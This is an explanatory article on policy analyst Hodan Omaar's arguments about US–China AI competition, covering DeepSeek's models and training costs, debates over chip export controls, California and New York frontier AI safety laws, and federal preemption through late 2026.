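# Hodan Omaar on US–China AI competition, DeepSeek and American strategy

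## Who Hodan Omaar is and how she assesses Chinese AI

Hodan Omaar is an AI policy analyst and a former senior policy manager at the Center for Data Innovation. The Center works on data and AI within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on science and technology policy. The United States and China are the two largest producers of advanced AI models, and American policymakers disagree about how much to focus on obstructing China versus advancing their own country's AI. Between 2024 and 2026, Omaar argued mostly for focusing on American progress. She considers China a real innovator in AI and thinks the United States should respond by adopting AI faster, regulating it lightly, investing public money and selling American systems abroad.

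Omaar has a master's degree in economics and mathematics from the University of Edinburgh. Before joining the Center for Data Innovation, she worked as a consultant on technology and risk in London and as a "crypto-economist" in Berlin, according to ITIF's staff page. The OECD's speaker page adds that she audited firms' IT security in London and built a financial model for storing data on a blockchain in Berlin. ITIF's page and the Center's author page both now describe her as a former senior policy manager, and neither lists a later job. In early December 2026, the newest item on ITIF's list of her publications was a piece from 26 April 2026 criticizing a Japanese draft code on AI and intellectual property.

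Besides China, Omaar wrote about data centers and the electricity grid, state AI safety laws and AI in healthcare. In March 2025 she briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on quantum technology. Her listed background is in economics and risk, with no mention of machine learning or Chinese studies. That fits her work on China, in which she compares indicators across countries and takes much of the detail about Chinese companies from outside experts.

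### ITIF's outlook and its funders

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and is its president. ITIF describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, but it has a definite point of view. It holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. It wants businesses, including large corporations, to compete under relatively few restrictions. It also wants "limited, but smart state action", such as support for research and skills and government use of new technology. Much of Omaar's policy advice, which combines few rules for developers with an active government that spends, was already ITIF's position.

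ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and TSMC, and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Some sell chips covered by American trade restrictions, and some build the models that state legislatures want to regulate, so they have a stake in the policies Omaar writes about. The page doesn't list amounts, and ITIF says it is editorially independent. The overlap is a good reason to look closely at her evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

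### Terms of the debate

AI needs computation for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the model each time someone uses it. Both depend on specialized chips, the main target of American export controls on AI. Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, and the American controls also cover the tools for making advanced chips.

Policy writers use the term "AI stack" for the layers an AI service needs: chips, data centers, models, software and standards. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, publishing the learned parameters (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Keeping the parameters secret gives only partial protection, because a competitor can train another model on a strong model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

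AI sovereignty is a country's wish to build its own AI or to set the terms on which foreign AI operates within its borders. Federal preemption means that a US national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Omaar advised the federal government in her 2025 submission, which she signed for the Center on 14 March 2025 in response to a White House request for comments on an AI Action Plan. The Trump administration published that plan, its AI strategy, on 23 July 2025.

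### The August 2024 report

Omaar's later commentary on China builds on ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), which she wrote for a series on whether China can innovate. The Smith Richardson Foundation, which is also on ITIF's donor list, funded the research. According to Research Money's *China has become a global innovator that threatens to eclipse the U.S*, Atkinson placed AI among the fields where China still lagged but was progressing quickly in the series' overall report.

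Omaar wrote case studies of two start-ups, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. She also interviewed experts on the Chinese industry and held a roundtable with them, letting participants stay anonymous. Finally, she gathered data on research papers, patents, talent and infrastructure (both data and computing power), and her main figures are mixed.

| Indicator in ITIF's report | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
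| AI companies, 2014–2024 | 1,944 | 9,500 |
| Investment in AI companies, 2014–2024 | $86 billion | $605 billion |
| Generative AI papers, as of 2023 | 12,450 | 12,030 |
| Places among the ten most-cited organizations in generative AI | 1 | 5 |
| Notable machine learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |
| AI patents also filed in another jurisdiction | 4% | 32% |
| Country of origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2022 | 26% | 28% |
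| Best score on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test, June 2024 | 77 | 81 |

From these inputs, Omaar confidently forecast that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States, if not surpassed it. She advised policymakers not to make containing China their priority. Four of her eight recommendations concern AI development: more private research spending, quicker federal funding, a national data strategy, and no policies that weaken American firms to China's benefit. The other four concern adoption and include a national roadmap, faster use of AI by federal agencies, and a tax credit for training workers.

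### What the indicators can and cannot show

Counts of this kind measure scale well, and repeated counts show the direction of change. They are much weaker evidence of who has the most capable models, and even weaker evidence of why.

China and the United States published nearly the same number of papers on generative AI, but of the ten organizations with the most-cited work, five were American and only one was Chinese. Other researchers were therefore making less use of the Chinese work. All the leading Chinese publishers were universities or research institutes, whereas ITIF's report credits much of the American strength to companies such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI. Citations are a better measure of quality than the number of papers, but they take time to accumulate and don't measure whether a country can turn its research into a leading model.

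Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centered AI, puts China ahead in AI publications, citations and patent grants. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. These figures cover all of AI, while Omaar compared only generative AI papers, but they show that China no longer trails in citations. Omaar had the direction right, but China's lead in citations has not brought a lead in models. The United States released 50 notable models in 2025 and China released 30. The model count needs some care, because Stanford HAI takes it from a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, and a model counts as Chinese if even one author is at a Chinese institution.

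China's huge lead in AI patents may mean little. Chinese organizations filed about four times as many AI patents as American ones in 2022. But hardly any of those first filed in China were later filed in another jurisdiction, and applicants usually pay for foreign protection only when they think an invention is worth it. ITIF's report offers two explanations for the large Chinese total: Chinese firms have more data to build inventions on, and a 2017 revision of the examination guidelines widened what counts as patentable. Omaar adds that other lawyers read the revision as bringing China closer to Europe's stricter approach.

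The investment figures have a different weakness, because they depend on how an AI company is defined. The table's 1,944 Chinese companies come from a commercial database. A few paragraphs later, Omaar cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese government funds alone had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, about five times as many firms as the table counts in total. Beraja and colleagues cover a longer period and include firms in big data, robotics and automation, and Omaar does warn that definitions vary. Still, the sevenfold American lead in investment uses the narrower count, and the report doesn't give a single figure for how much has been invested in Chinese AI.

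Her most informative data may be on talent. They come from the think tank MacroPolo, which used papers at a leading AI conference as a proxy for elite researchers. Between 2019 and 2022, China's share of the top 2 percent of researchers rose from 10 to 26 percent, while the American share fell from 35 to 28 percent. These shares are based on where researchers come from, though, and more of China's best researchers end up in the United States than anywhere else. The share of top researchers who work in China also rose over the same period, from 11 to 28 percent.

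Only the SuperCLUE scores compare models directly. In April 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 79 to 73, and by June the lead had shrunk to four points. SuperCLUE tests ability in Chinese, which should give Chinese developers an advantage. This makes the American lead notable, but it also makes the narrowing gap poor evidence about the frontier in general.

Omaar uses her case studies to answer the charge that Chinese firms only copy. Zhipu's language model, GLM, is the better of her two examples. Google trained BERT to guess hidden words from the text on both sides, which helps a model interpret text. OpenAI trained GPT to predict each word from the words before it, which helps a model write. Zhipu's researchers hid parts of a text and trained GLM to fill them in one piece after another, which gave a single model some of both abilities. The work was original, though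 it used the transformer design that Google scientists had introduced in 2017.

Moonshot specializes in very long texts. In March 2024 the company claimed that its chatbot Kimi could take in 2 million Chinese characters at once, which ITIF's report compares with 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is loose because a token, the unit of text a model processes, need not equal one character. The two cases show that some Chinese start-ups do their own research, but not how common this is. They are also not independent of each other, since a cofounder of Moonshot studied under a founder of Zhipu at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

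Omaar's forecast was less precise than it sounded, though that does not make it unreasonable. She gave no date and no measure by which to judge that China had caught up. She also made a stronger claim in ITIF's press release (2024) than in the report. In the release, she said that China was "producing cutting-edge models that exceed those of its global peers", whereas the report reads, "U.S. models currently outperform them." The trend has since moved in the direction she forecast. Rogelberg (2026), covering the Stanford index for Fortune, wrote that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance.

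### Developing new AI and deploying existing AI

In June 2024, a DeepSeek model tied for third place in the SuperCLUE ranking. Omaar noted that the start-up was new to the ranking, but she chose other firms for her case studies. Seven months later, DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors and drew wide attention to China's AI industry. Omaar's indicators had shown that the industry was rising but had not singled out DeepSeek.

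The National Press Foundation's *NPF China DeepSeek Webinar Transcript* (2025) records an online briefing for journalists on 20 March 2025, at which the moderator asked Omaar how important DeepSeek and Manus were. Manus was a newly launched Chinese AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user). Omaar answered that the two showed different strengths. She said DeepSeek had done new research and turned it into a model comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the makers of Manus had combined existing capabilities, some of them Western, into a product that people found easy to use. She called the first "developing the new" and the second "deploying the existing", and said "China is doing both and China is good at both". Both mattered, she argued, because a country competes through products that many people adopt, and either approach can produce them.

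Christopher Tang, a professor at UCLA, divided the two countries' strengths differently. He thought the United States led in pure science and that China's strength lay in applying other people's ideas, helped by having far more engineers. The National Press Foundation's summary of the event, *China's 'Frugal Innovation' Gives Them Competitive Edge* (2025), takes its title from "frugal innovation", his phrase for making do with second-tier chips. Omaar's claim goes further than his, and DeepSeek is evidence for the part about research.

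She had less evidence about deployment. Manus was only weeks old, and her 2024 ITIF report sorts its metrics into research, patents, talent and infrastructure, none of which measures how many firms or people use AI. The report's material on deployment is mostly about intentions. It describes a government initiative called AI+, whose details Beijing had not yet specified, and cites one expert's remark that Chinese strategy favors specialized industrial uses over general-purpose chatbots. Omaar may well have been right that China is good at deployment, but she would need adoption figures to show it.

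She was more specific about where Chinese start-ups come from. All five of the leading generative AI companies before DeepSeek had some tie to Tsinghua, she told the journalists, and she asked them to imagine OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale AI and Databricks all coming out of Stanford. (Her report had credited the university's faculty and alumni with founding four of the five.)

Omaar also gave some early views on American policy at the same briefing. According to the National Press Foundation's transcript, she said government should get the rules right and push adoption in healthcare, education and city services, where she thought market incentives were too weak to do it. She agreed with another panelist, Susan Aaronson of George Washington University, that the United States had no clear vision of AI governance to champion abroad. As an example, she said the African Union had moved toward China's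 approach partly because the United States offered no credible alternative, and that American policymakers needed to "wake up" to that.

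## DeepSeek and export controls: the evidence from models and chips

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 18 percent, a loss of $589 billion in market value. They rose about 9 percent the next day. The two models led people in Washington to argue about whether export controls on chips were working.

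### What V3 cost to train

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek (2024) counted 2.788 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H800 chips. Almost all of it, 2.664 million hours, went on pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million. The hours are consistent with the hardware the company described, a cluster of 2,048 H800s that took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 55 days for all of pre-training.

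The $5.6 million figure covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and it also excludes the cost of developing R1. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim likened building a model to a chemical experiment in which many mixtures fail before one works. They added that DeepSeek also ran a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips. The figure is therefore roughly what someone who already had DeepSeek's method would pay to rent the chips and repeat the run. Britney Nguyen, a reporter at Quartz, told the National Press Foundation's briefing that start-up founders she had interviewed didn't believe even the chip count and suspected DeepSeek's parent fund of stockpiling chips.

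If the reported hours are right, V3 was still very efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took about eleven times as many hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed comparably or worse. Much of the saving probably comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster and takes less memory.

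### Omaar's comments on DeepSeek

Omaar responded the same month in *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can't Afford to Get Wrong* (2025), arguing that DeepSeek was typical of a strong Chinese industry. She pointed to more than 250 generative AI start-ups and to Alibaba's Qwen model, which she said beat GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude on several of the tests that had made DeepSeek famous. This is her best point, because several good models from different companies are harder to attribute to luck.

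Her other two points are less well supported. She called China's success "politically engineered", and her main evidence was that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out. That shows the government had noticed DeepSeek, but not that it had built the company, and by Omaar's own account Beijing backs companies after they prove themselves. She also argued that Chinese firms can merge and form partnerships more freely than American ones, and urged policymakers to avoid "short-sighted antitrust actions". Her example was a rumored deal between DeepSeek and ByteDance, but DeepSeek had built its models without such a deal.

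The article doesn't mention export controls, even though they dominated the American debate about DeepSeek that week. Inside AI Policy also quoted her on DeepSeek in a February story about antitrust. ITIF's *Tech Sector Argues Antitrust Rules Are Hobbling U.S. AI Advances* (2025) records the quotation but doesn't reproduce it. She made her fullest argument about the controls in March.

### The case against the controls in the 2025 submission

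Omaar doubted the export controls before DeepSeek became famous. Her 2024 report found that they had achieved "limited success", according to the South China Morning Post's *US Chokehold on China's AI Progress 'Unlikely to Succeed'*. In her submission to the White House, Omaar (2025) called them a "whack-a-mole approach" that did little to slow China but weakened American companies abroad. She cited a February 2025 article by her colleague Daniel Castro for that judgment and added two arguments of her own.

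Omaar made a technical argument that the controls were not "effectively bottlenecking" Chinese AI. Washington designed them to keep China from training the most advanced models, but she argued that progress was coming increasingly from inference, the computing a model does when it runs. Reasoning models, AI agents and systems that automate AI research do much of their computing at this stage. Inference depends less on raw computing speed and more on memory than training does, so older or weaker chips remain useful. China had stockpiled A100s and could still legally buy Nvidia's H20, which beats the more powerful H100 at some inference tasks.

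Omaar also argued on commercial grounds that Chinese companies were getting around the controls with stockpiles, inference chips and domestic production, while American chip companies were losing one of the world's largest AI markets. American AI developers, she argued, risked exclusion from systems built on Chinese hardware. She supported keeping targeted restrictions on "countries of concern", even if they worked "more as hurdles than roadblocks", but wanted the government to put the global market share of American firms first.

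The section ends with a call for tougher export controls. Omaar wanted the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, to cover the components of AI chips and the materials for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. She wanted American rules to apply to any technology that uses American intellectual property, wherever it is made, and stricter enforcement against suppliers who help Chinese firms through intermediaries in countries such as Malaysia.

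This is hard to reconcile with what comes before it, because if the controls barely slow China and they hurt American firms, extending them looks like a mistake. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish finished chips from the inputs China needs to make its own. American companies earn money and influence by selling chips, while Chinese chipmakers depend on foreign memory and machinery that they can't easily replace. A government could therefore restrict the inputs tightly while being fairly relaxed about chip sales. Omaar's last sentence on the subject supports a similar reading. She warned that without tighter rules, American firms would lose sales while the country gained little in return, so she may be objecting that leaky controls hurt American firms as much as strict ones would.

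Neither reading fully removes the problem. Omaar never proposed selling China more advanced chips, and a rule that follows American intellectual property around the world is too broad to call "targeted". It would also affect suppliers in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. She gave no estimate of how much American companies were losing or how much the controls slowed China, so it is hard to tell whether a control slows China enough to justify those losses.

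### The rules that DeepSeek got around

DeepSeek's success is evidence about the controls of October 2022, which were looser than those in force when V3 came out. The 2022 rules limited a chip's computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and according to RAND's analysis, it matched the performance of the banned H100. The Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month but didn't ban the H800 until October 2023, which gave Chinese companies a year to buy it.

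| Nvidia chip | Could Chinese companies buy it legally? | Role in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until the 2022 rules | DeepSeek had 10,000; still useful for inference |
| H100 | No | The standard of comparison |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | DeepSeek trained V3 on it |
| H20 | Until April 2025, and again by August 2025 | Omaar's example of a good inference chip |
| H200 | Yes, after a decision reported in February 2026 | Eases China's shortage of computing power |

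Lin and Heim argued that if the stricter rules had come earlier, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes a similar argument about timing. Companies use chips for years, so controls have more effect as stockpiles age and the banned chips improve. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the case for controls hard to disprove, because their defenders can attribute any early Chinese success to the delay.

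### Why inference could make chip limits matter more

Omaar's source for her claim about the H20 was *Ban the H20*, a guest post by Venkat Somala that the newsletter ChinaTalk had published a week earlier. Somala started from the same three trends as Omaar (reasoning models, agents and automated research) but reached the opposite conclusion about policy.

Somala attributed the H20's strength at inference to its memory. A model generates one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch stored data about all the earlier ones. This takes most of the chip's time, so it uses only about 10 percent of its computing capacity, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its memory connection is faster. In some conditions it generates 20 percent more tokens per second than the H100. Somala concluded that the United States should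 restrict the H20 immediately, before China could accumulate more of them. Lin and Heim had asked for the same thing in February, and the Foundation for American Innovation in January.

Somala has the stronger argument on this point. If inference now drives progress, a country gains more from owning many inference chips, and their omission from existing rules is a reason to consider covering them. Omaar used his evidence without telling her readers what he concluded from it. Some of that evidence does support her, though. Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a current one, and he accepted that limits on the newest hardware would not stop China's capacity from growing.

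He is less convincing when he suggests that a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency could more than make up for having a fifteenth of the hardware. DeepSeek had published its methods, and as RAND researchers pointed out, American companies can apply them to much larger stocks of chips.

China's own chip production, another of Omaar's reasons for doubting the controls, was small in 2025. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected Huawei to make only about 200,000 AI chips that year. Somala reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000. Both figures are well below the roughly one million weakened Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024. David Feith (2026), who supports the controls, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that China's best chips were "falling further behind"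 American ones, partly because of the controls.

### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more inventive?

Some critics of the controls went further than Omaar. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up. Engineers who can't buy unlimited computing power have to use what they have well, and once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary recommends outrunning China through investment and light regulation, which is close to Omaar's general position. Like ITIF, Brookings receives donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

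The claim about scarcity is probably partly true. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought that limits on computing power had likely prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. But this doesn't mean that DeepSeek progressed faster than it would have with more chips. Lin and Heim noted that for twelve years, better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so much of the improvement would have come anyway. Scarcity also reduces the number of experiments a lab can run. Lin and Heim argued that if less computing power led to better AI, small start-ups would be ahead of the companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

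Liang's view also counts against the Brookings argument. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang has an obvious interest in getting the bans lifted, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were helping him.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the articles' titles suggest. The RAND article describes the controls as "cumulative constraints" rather than absolute barriers, which is close to Omaar's description of them as hurdles. The two sides differ mainly over how much a delay is worth and what the United States should give up to get it.

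### Chip sales to China after the submission

The Trump administration banned sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, a month after Omaar's submission. By August it was allowing them again in return for a 15 percent fee. *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025) discusses this arrangement. The administration later decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 as well. The strict version of the controls has therefore never been tested over a long, uninterrupted period.

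The H200 decision partly tests Omaar's commercial argument. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the sales would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term. The policy was also supposed to keep China using American chips, but they saw no sign that this was working, because China was still pushing to build its own AI stack. Nvidia gets the revenue, but the sales do not seem to create lasting dependence on American chips, which weakens the idea that market access would keep American firms inside China's AI industry.

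Omaar's request for tighter controls on inputs has held up better. Testimony in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* attributes much of China's recent progress in making advanced chips to gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. Miller and colleagues also suggested that high-bandwidth memory and manufacturing tools may matter more than the H20. Omaar's request was partly out of date on memory, however, because the United States had already restricted exports of that memory in December 2024, after a delay that let Chinese firms stockpile it.

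In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several more export control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

### The gap in 2026 and the dispute over distillation

Estimates of the American lead depend on how analysts measure it. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* cites Stanford's finding that R1 matched the best American AI in February 2025 and that an Anthropic model has since regained a narrow lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* estimates that the best Chinese models are several months or more behind, with the United States clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks for agents. These findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

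A shortage of computing power seems to explain part of the remaining gap. Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to both the export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. So the controls may well be slowing China, but they don't account for the whole American lead.

American critics also cite distillation to explain how China got so close. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood argued that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts with American AI companies, collect huge numbers of answers and train their own models on them. He named R1 as the first well-known case and said that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, have accused Chinese companies of doing this. If he is right, Omaar was too generous when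 she wrote that Chinese start-ups "aren't copying Western advances". Distillation also helps developers get around chip controls, because they can benefit from an American company's expensive research without owning the same hardware.

But distillation can't explain everything, because a model's answers don't show how to build a cheaper model, and Chinese labs have done a lot of original work on that. In testimony for the same hearing, Kyle Chan described a DeepSeek method, since adopted by Z.ai, that cuts the computing and memory a model needs to process text. He also described a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost. Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu, so both companies Omaar chose as case studies in 2024 are among Chan's examples.

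Omaar's 2024 forecast that China would match or surpass the United States has been fairly accurate. By Stanford's measure, China drew level within six months of her report, but it did not stay level or move ahead. Her prediction that American efforts to hold China back would probably fail is harder to judge. Those efforts have not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the best in the world, but they have probably helped keep those companies a few months behind.

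## Regulation, federal research and a national strategy

Most of Omaar's advice concerned US domestic policy. Part of it rests on the claim that restrictive American rules help China in the AI race. That is true only if the rules raise compliance costs, those costs slow the development or deployment of AI, and the delay is long enough to affect the race.

Omaar offers evidence only on compliance costs. She compared two state laws, found duplicate duties and wrote that duplication "drains resources from innovation", but she didn't estimate the cost of compliance or name a model that was delayed. She asserted the link between regulation and competition with China without supporting it. *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, her July 2025 statement on the administration's plan, said that beating China required, among other things, "removing regulatory frictions that slow development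 and deployment". Neither of her articles on state AI safety laws mentions China.

### Her case against the California and New York laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, it was the first enforceable American framework for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

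Omaar liked much of the California law. In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025), she called incident reporting vital, because regulators can learn from real failures, and praised the whistleblower protections. She also preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits against fixed safety requirements, whereas SB 53 lets large companies write and publish their own safety frameworks. She objected that the revenue threshold penalizes companies for their size instead of their risk, and that the computing threshold misses smaller models that are still capable. She thought these flaws might not have outweighed the benefits in a federal law.

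Omaar therefore objected mainly to states making the rules. This makes the claim about China much narrower, because she was willing to accept a federal law with the same duties, which would also cost companies money. She opposed making companies pay that cost several times. She predicted that other states would copy California's idea but change the details, as they had with privacy laws.

Three months later, in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026), Omaar treated New York as the first example.

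| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reporting when lives are in immediate danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Paying for oversight | State budget | Fees on large developers |
| Disclosing owners | No | Everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms New York's 72-hour deadline. It also gives New York's 24-hour deadline for emergencies, which matches California's and which Omaar left out of her comparison. A developer can meet both states' deadlines by reporting emergencies within 24 hours and all other critical incidents within 72. The additional burden is then a second set of filings, a fee and an ownership statement, which seems small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Omaar called this burden a "compliance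 tax" but did not say how large it was.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would pay to comply with the New York law, supported it. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, both told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for policy overall, though they still wanted a single national standard. Their support doesn't show that the law costs nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law seriously slows them down.

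Her prediction about the other states looks better. Illinois has since passed the first American law requiring yearly independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, a requirement she was glad California left out. If ten states required different audits, complying could be a serious expense rather than the nuisance of following two nearly identical laws.

Omaar also argued that the states' differences prove that they can't regulate AI safety well. She wrote that either California's law is inadequate or New York's changes, which demand faster reports, are unnecessary. This argument is weak, because nobody yet knows which deadline works better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the opposing view, that experiments are worth more than uniformity while AI is changing fast. Omaar argued more convincingly that managing catastrophic risk needs federal authority, because a state can't compel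 developers elsewhere or police how people in other states misuse a model.

Omaar supports some state action. In March 2026 she recommended Utah's approach to AI in healthcare, which uses regulatory sandboxes (arrangements that let companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed).

### Would safety rules lose the race?

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies most directly to the claim. It accepts that regulation and progress can conflict, but argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". This seems right for laws like SB 53, because reporting an incident takes some staff time, while chips, electricity and capital determine how large a model a company can train. It is less clearly right for stricter rules, such as a requirement that the government approve each model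 before release.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She declared the China argument "debunked" because California's law had been in force since January and many of the world's top AI companies were still there. That claim is too strong. Companies rarely move their headquarters within a year over a reporting rule, and by Omaar's account moving wouldn't exempt them, since they have to follow the rules of every state where they operate. Still, Trahan's evidence makes a large, immediate harm unlikely.

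Since August 2023, China has also made companies responsible for the content that their public generative AI services produce, and required security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. Chinese companies have nearly caught up with American ones under these rules, so binding regulation doesn't by itself prevent fast progress. But the Chinese rules are largely about controlling content, so they don't show how much American safety rules would slow companies down.

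In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejected an assumption behind the whole argument, that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. If he is right, the United States has much less to lose from caution. But he is predicting what Beijing would choose to do, and the United States has never tested that prediction by slowing down.

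Susan Aaronson, who spoke at the same March 2025 briefing as Omaar, argued that AI will not be competitive if people don't trust it. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the winner will be the country that deploys AI widely while earning public trust. It says China may already be years ahead on deployment, and credits industrial policy and the close integration of design and production. This supports Omaar's emphasis on adoption but not her emphasis on regulatory friction, because it attributes China's lead to government action rather than to light regulation. But neither Aaronson's point nor the Stimson commentary establishes that a law like California's makes people trust AI more.

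### Federal preemption in late 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Republicans had put a ten-year ban on such rules into their 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The administration then tried to act without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

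- An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

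The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. Colorado replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court had settled the question for the state. At the time, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original act.

Omaar wrote in October 2025 that a durable law overriding the states would have to go through the normal process in Congress, and that Republicans would need Democratic votes. Events the following year supported her view. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is bipartisan. Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. As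 introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Apart from the audits, the bill is close to the federal law Omaar wanted.

She was less accurate about how California's law would affect Congress. She expected it to make a compromise harder to reach by giving Republicans something to oppose. Instead, a Republican cosponsored a bill on much the same subjects within ten months, and Trahan credits the state laws with providing a blueprint.

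The bill has since moved away from Omaar's position. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Companies would still face different rules in different states, so Omaar's complaint about fragmentation would still apply. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill with narrower preemption in early 2027, though President Trump would have to sign it.

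### Making adoption the center of policy

The domestic part of the 2025 submission calls for an active government. Omaar wanted rapid adoption in every part of the economy to be the "cornerstone" of the AI Action Plan. She complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order told agencies to use AI but dealt mostly with the risks. She proposed that federal agencies write an adoption strategy for each sector with industry, remove unnecessary rules, and set "grand challenges", such as one for AI-powered factory robots. She said American manufacturers underused these robots because they are expensive and hard to integrate.

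Omaar asked the administration to use the existing National AI Initiative Office, created in Trump's first term, rather than a new agency. She wanted the office fully staffed and funded, with a clear mandate to speed up AI adoption.

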